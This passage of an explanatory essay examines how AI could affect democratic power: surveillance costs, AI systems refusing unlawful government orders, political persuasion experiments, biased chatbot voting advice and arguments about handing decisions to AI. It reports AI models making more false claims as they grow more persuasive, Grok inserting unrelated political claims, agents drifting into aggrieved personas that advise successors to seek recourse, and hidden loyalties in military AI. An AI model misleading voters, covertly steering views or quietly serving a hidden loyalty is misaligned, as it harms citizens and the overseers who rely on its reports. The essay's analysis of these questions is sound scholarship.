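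The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the price only halved each year, the bill would still be about $2 billion in 2030. Processing one image per second instead of one every ten seconds would multiply the cost by ten. The estimate also leaves out the cost of getting access to cameras that belong to shops and households, storing the results and sending someone to act on them. Even so, a government that wanted to watch only protesters or journalists could do it for a tiny fraction of $30 billion, and that seems the more likely abuse.

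Patel argues that much of this would be legal, because Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with banks, phone companies and email providers. That is too sweeping, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get long records of where someone's phone has been. But the ruling covers only some of the data companies hold.

### What could preserve the power to refuse

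The slow adoption of robots is the most straightforward source of reassurance. Armies and police forces need people to repair vehicles, guard buildings and make arrests, and robots cannot yet do most of this work. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but the lower figure assumes mass production and robots far better than today's. Governments could also adopt robots slowly out of caution, although a war might quickly end that caution. Slow adoption protects citizens better from a machine-run coup than from abusive tax audits or surveillance, which depend more on software and a few obedient officials than on robots.

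Competition between AI suppliers protects against only some dangers. If a military buys from several independent companies, a secret loyalty in one company's models is less likely to give anyone control of the whole force. Forethought recommends this, and also that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers works only while several companies can build equally good systems, and rising costs or a sudden lead in automated research could leave just one.

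Competition does much less to restrain a government, because a government can look for the most willing supplier. Patel notes that it can also pressure companies through electricity permits, competition law and its contracts with their business partners. He expects freely downloadable models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, so even if every leading company refused to help, that might delay such surveillance by only a year or so. The delay would still be useful if a legislature used it to pass a law.

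Patel puts more hope in AI models that have a firm sense of right and wrong. He recalls the East German border guards who did not shoot in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. If machines take over such jobs, he argues, some of them should be able to refuse too. Companies already write documents setting out when their models should refuse.

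The 2025 tariffs show how hard it would be to define an unlawful order. If AI had run the customs service when the President imposed them, a model could have refused to collect them. It would have been right about the law, as a divided Supreme Court eventually confirmed, but it would also have overridden both the President and the lower courts, which let collection continue during the case. Refusal is much easier to defend when the order is to cancel an election or arrest a judge. A model that refused only in flagrant cases like these would prevent fewer abuses, but people who disagree about politics might be able to trust it.

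Even a well-designed refusal lasts only until someone replaces or retrains the model. Officials could demand a version that doesn't refuse, as the Department of War demanded a contract without Anthropic's limits. Human employees would have to object at that point, before the new model took over their jobs. Outsiders would also need a way to check which model an agency was using, because citizens cannot rely on a refusal that officials can quietly remove.

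Wide access to AI would give more people the means to resist. But Patel doubts that citizens could use AI to check the government as effectively as the government could use it to watch them, because AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and the state already controls the army and police. Giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities would also increase the risk of a state too weak to govern.

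Hadshar's proposal avoids some of this difficulty. She wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have access to frontier AI, so that the executive is not the only one able to make sense of fast-moving events. They could use it to search large volumes of government records or find suspicious patterns in tax audits. They would also need substantial computing power, because a court with an ordinary chatbot subscription could do little against an agency running a million copies of a better model.

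## Does AI make citizens and representatives judge better or worse?

Access to frontier AI will help legislators, judges and voters hold the executive to account only if it improves their judgement. To judge well, a voter has to get the relevant facts right and choose what suits her own aims, even if democracy is for more than getting answers right. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether talking to an AI model changes people's minds. Someone who changes her mind may have learned something, or the model may have misled her, so the most useful experiments also checked the facts.

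### Conversations that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in Britain each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up with an earlier version, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

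Giving the models information about a participant never added more than one point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Facts, or what looked like facts, worked much better. When Hackenburg's team told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

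The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would produce a 26.5-point shift among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average condition.

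The persuasion does not seem to have depended on the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing factual claims eventually runs out of true ones. If so, a company that wanted to make its model more honest could do so without losing much persuasive power.

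In December 2025, *Nature* published similar experiments on elections by Rand, Hause Lin and others. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote.

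Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which makes the results harder to apply to a real campaign. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although they had instructions to stick to facts. Two campaigns could therefore give the same model these instructions and still mislead voters by different amounts.

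### AI against world champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still moved opinion about 4 points less than the AI.

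The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. People have little chance to think about 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, let alone check them.

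Participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied, and false claims made people feel they had learned as much as true ones did. This is probably the most worrying finding for voters' judgement in any of these experiments, because it means accuracy depends on the companies that build the models and the campaigns that use them.

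The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Talking to AI about politics can also inform people. A study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg's team, found that conversations with AI raised people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches. The results probably differ because of the instructions the models were given, since a model told to win an argument may leave out the best points on the other side.

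AI can also get people to act without changing their views much. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, and most of the effect on action came from people who already agreed with the cause.

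### Persuasion in everyday use

Few people would debate policy with a chatbot for ten minutes unless a researcher paid them, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to study persuasion in ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks before the experiment began. Some then got a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation allowed it. The rest kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

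Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden version by about 1, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The hidden version had few chances to persuade. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40 percent of its users never saw basic income mentioned. Users also rated it as more biased than the normal version and were less willing to keep using it.

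Timing explains part of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas people in the other group might have seen their last argument weeks before the final survey. Among those who had an opening within a day of that survey, the hidden version's effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's.

The result eases one common fear, that a company could swing an election by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. Cruder attempts are easier to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects like baseball, and newspapers soon reported it. But the experiment covered one issue for eight weeks, and Velez and his co-authors point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

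It also has less to do with people who go to a chatbot for political help, who are a small share of users. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. But more than a billion people use AI, so even a small share can include many voters.

### Finding statements that a group can accept

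The Habermas Machine is the best-known test of whether AI can help people reason together, which is a different task from winning an argument. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one with the broadest expected support. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups ended up less divided.

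That is a modest but useful advantage, especially since a machine could mediate thousands of groups at once. It does not show that the groups judged better. A group can agree on a vague or false statement, and the procedure would not necessarily correct a mistake all its members shared. The participants also had no power to decide anything, whereas people negotiating over an actual budget would have more reason to exaggerate their demands.

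Later work has looked at how people see their opponents. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans talked to a chatbot that took the side of one of the parties and either shared or opposed their opinion on an issue. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations, as a "Republican" chatbot would by agreeing with a Democrat. People who think better of their opponents may listen to them more, but that would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

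### Newspapers and voting advice

Hall's hope that AI will produce better-informed voters draws on Snyder and Strömberg's study of American newspapers. The study uses the fact that some congressional districts happen to closely match the area where a newspaper sells, which gives the paper good reason to cover the local member of Congress. Other districts are split among papers whose readers mostly live elsewhere.

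Comparing the two kinds of district gives good evidence that information improves both voters and politicians, but a chatbot is a poor substitute for a newspaper. A newspaper sends a reporter to meetings, while a chatbot mostly depends on what other people have already reported. A newspaper also prints the same story for everyone, including the politician, who can complain if it is wrong, whereas a chatbot answers each voter in private.

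An AI's recommendation can be useful to someone who has no idea which party to choose. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 election and asked it to recommend a party to each. They measured the gap between each voter and the recommended party on taxes, immigration and climate change, using an 11-point scale, and multiplied each gap by how important the voter considered the issue, from 1 to 5. A two-point gap on an issue rated 5 therefore counts for more than a six-point gap on an issue rated 1.

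For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It risked a worse match in just over 10 percent of cases. The gains were largest among people with little formal education or interest in politics, who are also the least likely to use existing voting advice websites. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. None of these voters received the advice, and many may have had good reasons for their choice, such as distrust of a party's leader, that a comparison on three issues does not capture.

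Tests elsewhere have found different biases. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models on 36,300 invented voter profiles for Japan's February 2026 election. The recommendations appropriately depended far more on policy views than on personal details. Changing a voter's policy views moved them by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing details such as gender or region moved them by at most 7. Yet all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* notes that these voters had other options, such as the Social Democratic Party and Reiwa.

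Hall's explanation is that the models could read a great deal on the Communist Party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A party could therefore get recommended more often by publishing more. A newspaper that blocks AI companies from using its articles, perhaps for good commercial reasons, may leave voters with worse advice. In Denmark, too, chatbots recommended some parties to invented voters far more often than others, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

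Ordinary voting advice websites have similar weaknesses. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about questions and weights substantially changed the recommendations. Outsiders can inspect a website's formula, but it is much harder for them to inspect how a language model arrives at its advice.

Some voters use chatbots carefully. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* describes a man who suspected his chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear. He told it to answer as a neutral third party and then went to hear the party leaders speak in person.

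### A thousand voters and one adviser

Even advice that improves every voter's judgement can make the electorate's decision worse. Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain why. Suppose people vote between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

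If 1,001 people vote and each is independently right 52 percent of the time, an average of about 520.5 will be right, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 15.8. That average is 20 more than half the voters, or roughly 1.3 standard deviations. The majority is therefore right about 90 percent of the time, far more often than any single voter.

If the voters all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80 percent of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 52 to 80 percent. But they are then all right or all wrong together, so the majority's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent.

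The adviser does not need many followers to have this effect. Suppose 100 people follow it and 901 stay independent. When the adviser is right, its followers cast 100 correct votes, and a correct majority needs only 401 more from the independents, who almost always provide them. When the adviser is wrong, all 501 correct votes must come from the independents, which happens less than 2 percent of the time. The majority is therefore right about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as if everyone had followed the adviser.

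| How the 1,001 people vote | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independently | 90 percent |
| 20 follow one adviser, the rest vote independently | 92 percent |
| 100 follow one adviser, the rest vote independently | 80 percent |
| All follow one adviser | 80 percent |
| All follow one of three independent advisers, in equal groups | 90 percent |
| All follow one of five independent advisers, in equal groups | 94 percent |

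When only a few voters follow an AI adviser, the majority's judgment improves slightly, because those voters choose better and are too few to outweigh everyone else. Competition among advisers helps much more. With three advisers that are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority judges as well as it did without advisers. With five, it judges better. But this depends on their mistakes being independent, which using different advisers doesn't guarantee. The five models in the Japanese test came from three companies and still made the same recommendation to left-leaning voters, probably because they drew on the same sources.

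The comparison also overstates how well voters judge without AI. They watch the same television and listen to the same party leaders, so they already share many mistakes. If they were each right 48 percent of the time instead of 52, the majority would be right only about 10 percent of the time, and an adviser right 80 percent of the time would be much better. An adviser right 95 percent of the time would do better than even the independent voters in the example. How much AI helps therefore depends on how badly people judge without it, which we can't calculate from the theorem.

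Most political questions also lack a single right answer. A new airport may be good for travellers and bad for people who live under the flight path. A good adviser would then give different voters different advice, and agreement among its users could be a sign that it was ignoring their interests. The theorem fits factual questions much better, such as whether a proposed tax would raise as much as its supporters promise.

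Representatives face the same problem in smaller numbers. If 101 legislators are each right 60 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all follow one model that is right 90 percent of the time, their majority is right only 90 percent of the time. Legislators debate before they vote, which gives them a chance to catch the model's mistakes, but only if some of them have learned about the bill without relying on the model. There is still little direct evidence on how AI affects legislators' judgement. Hall mentions a congressman who finds Claude invaluable for outlining legislation, which shows that it saves him work but not that it improves his bills.

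### Delegates that change their views

Unlike an adviser, an AI delegate acts for its user, and Hall's experiments show several ways this can go wrong. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, he and two colleagues report that AI agents given repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. One agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a note advising its successor to "look for mechanisms of recourse or dialogue".

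Hall is concerned that the views the agents express change as they work, though he does not think they were conscious or rebelling. Much of the job would be dull, such as reading planning applications for months, so a delegate's expressed views might change most during the work that people would most like to hand over. The experiment measured what agents wrote about their values, and it is less clear how much such changes would affect how they vote.

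In another test, Hall had AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. It matched professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but he could easily reverse its answer by slightly rewording a proposal. People answering opinion polls are also sensitive to wording, but the danger is greater with AI delegates because someone writing a proposal could test thousands of versions on a copy of the model before publishing one. A wording that fooled the copy would probably fool every delegate running on the same model.

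Hall also asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves. As he recounts in Free Systems, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. He thinks better design can solve this, and he may well be right, since people also had to learn how to run meetings. But this early result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI delegates will be faster than legislatures.

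There is some evidence on the other side. *Generative AI voting* simulated AI representatives in three American presidential elections and in a vote on city projects, and concluded that fair collective choice can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies. That is plausible when the models err in different directions or when the voting rule spreads benefits among several groups. Fairness would be much harder to preserve if every AI representative made the same mistake in a vote between two candidates.

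### Hundreds of questions on the ballot

Schneier and Sanders are more hopeful about AI proxies. In AI Frontiers, they observe that ballot measures, which let citizens vote directly on a law, usually offer a crude choice between yes and no. A popular idea can fail because of a small flaw in its wording, and its supporters may have to wait years to try again. A proxy that could predict its user's views could handle hundreds of questions, consider several versions of each and ask her whenever it was unsure. She could correct its guesses, so both of them would learn how often it needed to consult her.

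The strongest reason for caution about AI proxies is that people form many of their political opinions by arguing with others and finding out what a policy would cost, so they do not have a complete set for a proxy to read. If a proxy generates an opinion for its user about a water authority she has never heard of, and she accepts it, the proxy has partly created the opinion it is supposed to represent. Letting her correct its guesses does not help much, because she has no earlier opinion to compare them with.

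*Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries in which a quarter favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Most of them had not yet used a chatbot, and their answers may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of AI.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), the political scientist David Altman expects AI to change direct democracy even if people keep casting their own votes. He argues that votes started by citizens can act as a safety valve, because angry people can change a law without protesting in the streets. He thinks this works only where people debate the question properly and civil society is strong. Until now, anyone who wanted such a vote needed lawyers to draft the text, volunteers to collect signatures and money to campaign.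 AI makes drafting, collecting signatures and campaigning cheaper, so Altman expects more votes, with less debate before them.

He illustrates this with an invented European country in 2029. A well-funded group uses AI to draft a law deporting undocumented migrants, finds sympathetic signers, and fills online forums with fake neighbours who support it. The measure wins 58 percent of the vote, and the country falls into a constitutional crisis.

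The experiments support parts of this story better than others. AI did get many more people to sign petitions, mostly people who already sympathised. Ballot measures may also be easier to influence than elections between well-known candidates. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in the research Rand worked on came from 500 people discussing a Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelics. But Altman's story relies heavily on messages tailored to each voter's values and fears, and tailoring has added very little in the experiments so far. He also counts the 2016 Brexit vote as an early warning, although today's chatbots did not exist then.

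The cost of the old system kept out badly drafted proposals, but it also kept out people who could not afford a lawyer, while a rich industry could always pay for every step. Schneier and Sanders would welcome cheaper drafting for that reason. Altman argues that well-funded groups will gain more than ordinary citizens, because they can also afford to simulate a mass movement. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. A good test would compare who sponsors and wins ballot measures before and after AI drafting became common.

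Altman proposes several safeguards, including labels on AI-generated political content, heavy penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a compulsory period of public debate after a measure qualifies for the ballot and before people vote on it. He concedes that labels are easy to remove. The debate period has better support, since most of AI's effect on opinion wore off within months in the contest with the debaters. But campaigns could respond by saving their persuasion for the last week before the vote. The delay also wouldn't affect the petition itself, because a signature given after a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot still counts if the signer later changes her mind.

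## If machines decided better, should people still decide?

Most worries about AI advisers and delegates concern their mistakes, which better models could remove. Suppose that happened, and an AI system reliably made better political decisions than voters, legislators or officials. There would then be a simple argument for handing decisions over to it:

1. Political power should go to whoever decides best.
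2. AI will decide best.
3. So AI should hold political power, or steer the people who hold it.

A country could also end up there without anyone accepting the argument. Officials with a backlog might start by consulting an AI system, then treat its recommendation as the default, and after some years forget how to overrule it. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, thinks this kind of habit may do more lasting damage than the dangers that make headlines.

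### Brennan's case for competent rule

The idea that the best judges should rule goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. Jason Brennan (2011) gave a modern version of it in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, which starts with juries. Suppose a jury convicts a man while ignoring the evidence, or because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks the man has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it is correct. He concludes that nobody should lose life, liberty or property through a decision that other people made incompetently or unreasonably.

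Voters also impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan applies the same principle to elections. He would let only competent citizens vote, and discusses an exam as one way to select them. Democracies already exclude children for lack of competence, so he sees his proposal as extending to adults a rule that everyone accepts.

But Brennan's principle disqualifies incompetent people without entitling experts, or whoever else decides best, to rule. He allows that a voter who knows nothing about the candidates might still be competent if she follows a sister whose judgement she has good reason to trust. The same would presumably apply to a voter with a good AI adviser, so better AI could weaken his case for taking votes away.

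AI could also strengthen the case. Brennan's principle rests on the claim that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk, and whether a risk is undue depends on the alternatives. A surgeon who set a broken leg without an X-ray in 1890 was doing his best, but one who did so today would be negligent. If AI became far better than people at predicting recessions, a finance minister who ignored it might be negligent too. That would be a good reason to require her to consult it, but she could do so without having to obey it.

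### From knowing better to being in charge

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), the philosopher David Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The fallacy is to conclude that people who know best should therefore rule. Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) gives the example of a doctor, whose right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise alone does not provide one.

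Estlund's test is whether every reasonable point of view could accept the justification for someone's power. He excludes crazy and vicious views but includes many mistaken ones. For example, even if the pope could communicate directly with God, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so nobody could justify ruling them on that ground.

He doesn't think fairness alone justifies democracy either, because flipping a coin would be just as fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately disagrees with a verdict must not free the prisoner, even if the verdict is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer in a way that reasonable people can accept. Similarly, democracy has to do better than chance, but it does not have to be the most accurate method available.

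Estlund's test protects democracy better on some questions than on others. Nobody can settle by experiment whether the pope speaks for God, but people can check forecasts. If an AI system had predicted the effects of tax changes better than every finance ministry for 20 years, it would be hard to call doubts about its skill reasonable. But that record would not settle disagreements about what taxes are for.

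A well-informed ruler can also have hidden faults. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund objects to giving educated people extra votes because they might share prejudices that outweigh the benefits of their education. An AI model could likewise be expert in economics but biased towards its developer's interests in ways nobody had noticed. Testing may not reveal this bias. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) makes a similar point about exams for voters, which can measure knowledge but not whether someone wants to vote morally.

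Thomas Mulligan argues that no form of government, including democracy, could pass Estlund's test. Brennan accepts the test and admits that rule by the competent fails it, but thinks such rule is still less unjust than letting incompetent people decide. These objections are serious, but they don't show that knowing best gives anyone a right to rule.

Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that there is little point in obeying an expert if working out whom to trust is as hard as working out the answer, and that citizens in a divided society would have reason to follow different experts. This argument does not depend on doubting experts. If half the country trusted one company's model and the other half trusted a rival's, neither model would have authority over everyone.

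### Good results and self-rule

People who value democracy as self-rule, and not only for its results, would still object to a machine that decided better. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, defends self-rule by arguing that society must treat people as equals in a way they can see. Citizens disagree about justice, so they can't tell from the laws alone whether they are being treated as equals, but they can all recognise an equal say in making those laws.

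Christiano thinks that disregarding a democratic law is in effect "treating myself like a god or the others like children" (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority*, 2016). This is a good objection to a professor who demands ten votes, but a weaker one to letting AI make every decision, because no citizen would have a say and so none would rank above any other.

Christiano could answer that some company or government would have trained the machine, and the people who could retrain it would rank above everyone else. Even if nobody owned the machine, it would leave an important interest unprotected. According to a review of his book *The Constitution of Equality*, people need an equal say partly to correct for one another's biases. Citizens without a say could not correct the machine's biases, and it would treat them much as a good parent treats a child.

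Christiano thinks a democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates basic rights, such as by taking away an innocent citizen's vote. A court may then strike it down if courts do this reliably, though it would have been better for the legislature to decide properly. He keeps the exceptions narrow, so an AI system could not overrule voters merely because it had a better economic policy. An epidemic that only the AI system could stop in time is a harder case. Many people would accept some loss of self-rule to save a million lives, but Christiano's theory does not specify how much is acceptable.

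### Whether AI would decide best

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse group of people who reason together can outperform the most capable individual. Lazar and Manuali draw on her work in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) to explain how. Politics pools knowledge scattered among many people and makes them correct one another. Active citizens also come up with proposals that nobody could have derived from a survey of existing opinions.

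Estlund illustrates a related idea from Aristotle with an exam. The best student would usually score higher in a team with the next few best than alone. By the same reasoning, an AI system that makes better decisions than a parliament may still do worse than a parliament that uses the system's advice.

This argument may stop applying if AI becomes much wiser than people. Aristotle made an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would only do harm. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Landemore's argument depends on minds being of broadly the same kind, so it may not apply to superintelligence. Estlund adds that a wise elite could listen to public debate and then vote without the public. An AI system could do the same, so the value of diverse knowledge is a better reason for AI to consult citizens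 than for citizens to keep the vote.

The claim that AI will decide best also needs a standard for "best." Brennan imagines one candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties, and another who would protect them but cause a recession. A good model could estimate both effects, but choosing between the candidates requires deciding how much liberty is worth how much growth. People settle that kind of question through politics, and the claim assumes it has already been answered. Estlund believes that moral questions have correct answers. If he is right, a superior mind might find them, but citizens would still need a way to tell that it had.

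Even people who care only about results might not want the best decision-maker to decide, because someone else might produce a better outcome. Lippert-Rasmussen observes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the options available can depend on who is choosing. Taxpayers might accept a steep tax that they had voted for but evade the same tax if a machine imposed it, so an imperfect choice by voters could work better than the best choice open to the machine.

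### What the losing side can check

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in public decisions. He worries most about decisions whose reasons people cannot understand. Suppose software issues court summonses for tax fraud and an inspector can cancel them. If the software's reasons are too complicated for any human to follow, the inspector has little basis for cancelling a summons.

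Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. A Dutch scandal supports this view. Sorota reports that more than 20,000 families were falsely accused of benefit fraud after the government introduced automated checks, and that the scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. The false accusations probably hurt the families more than not knowing how the software worked. Sorota argues that a clear explanation wouldn't have been enough, because people also need a way to challenge the decision.

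The ability to challenge decisions is central to Lazar and Manuali's account of what democracies may automate. They would keep language models out of the formal procedures that settle conflicts, because a defeated minority needs a reason to accept the outcome. Losers of a vote can ask for a recount. But if a model has combined everyone's opinions into one statement, a second run might produce a different one, and the losers can't easily tell whether somebody manipulated the first. They also wouldn't let AI agents take citizens' place in politics, because people develop civic virtue by participating themselves and change their minds by meeting opponents.

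They are more open to AI outside formal decisions, where it could translate debates, help people find reliable information or moderate discussions. They would also let officials use it to summarise public consultations once it is accurate enough. They doubted that the models of 2024 were accurate enough, but newer models may be. Greater accuracy would not resolve their point that people who lose a decision need to be able to check the result for themselves.

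### An AI that sets taxes for goals voters chose

Suppose voters approve two goals. The government must raise another $100 billion a year, and the poorest fifth of households must pay no more than they do now. An AI system then writes the tax schedule.

More than one tax schedule can meet the goals. The system could raise $70 billion from salaries and $30 billion from inheritances, or the other way round, but a young surgeon from a poor family would much prefer the second schedule. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, finds the same difficulty in telling judges and AI models what to do in cases that lawmakers did not foresee. He quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who blamed it partly on our "relative indeterminacy of aim". The system could present several schedules, explain who would pay more under each, and let the legislature choose.

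Any taxpayer could object to the tax schedule, because it is a public rule. The surgeon can work out her own bill and compare it with an heir's without knowing how the system designed the schedule. Opacity therefore matters much less here than in Danaher's example, where software singles out individuals.

The finance minister would have to answer for the schedule in parliament. Rost describes how this kind of accountability works for central banks. Their staff usually know more about money than legislators do, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. Courts have also tried to keep software in an advisory role. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a secret commercial tool that predicts reoffending, but did not let them treat its score as decisive. A minister can keep the AI system in an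 advisory role only if she has economists who can find faults in its work.

Parliament could reverse the schedule by restoring the previous year's. It could also make every schedule expire after 12 months, so that keeping one would require a new vote. Keeping some treasury staff who can write a tax law without the system would make reversal much easier. With these protections, people who value self-rule have little reason to object, because citizens choose the goals and their representatives make the final decision.

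### An AI that chooses the goals

Suppose the system also decides what taxes are for. It concludes, perhaps correctly, that the country spends too much on pensioners and too little on people who will be born after 2100, so it cuts pensions to pay for research.

A pensioner can complain, but she can't show that the system missed its target, because the system chose that target. Rost argues that evaluating such a system would be circular, because citizens would need measures of success, and judging whether those measures captured what matters might take abilities that only the system has.

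Nobody would really have to answer for the decision either. Voters could dismiss the minister who announced the cuts, but her successor would announce the same ones. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that people regard as superintelligent. Politicians who disagreed would seem to be disputing a correct answer.

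A time limit might not help much. In 458 BC the Romans gave Cincinnatus emergency powers for up to six months, and he resigned after 16 days, once he had dealt with the crisis. Rost thinks arrangements like this worked because other Romans could judge what a dictator was doing and punish him for overstaying. People could not judge or punish a system that far surpassed them.

The constitution could instead let voters reject the system's goals for any reason. But then voters would still be choosing the goals, with the AI as their adviser. If they could reject a goal only by proving the system wrong, they would rarely succeed, and they would be living under the kind of kindly master that republicans object to.

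A milder proposal is to have AI work out which goals citizens would choose if they had time to think. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* accepts this as a way for people to learn about themselves, but not as a binding decision. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* adds that democracy is a process in which people decide together and are accountable for doing so. Even a correct prediction of someone's vote doesn't count as her vote, because she can change her mind until she casts it.

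Voters might also deliberately hand over the choice of goals to an AI system. This would resemble a patient's consent to surgery, except that a patient consents only for herself. If 60 percent of voters approved the handover, they would be deciding for the other 40 percent and for everyone too young to vote. Those people would have much less reason to object if a later majority could take the power back through a procedure the system did not control.

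### Where this leaves the four positions

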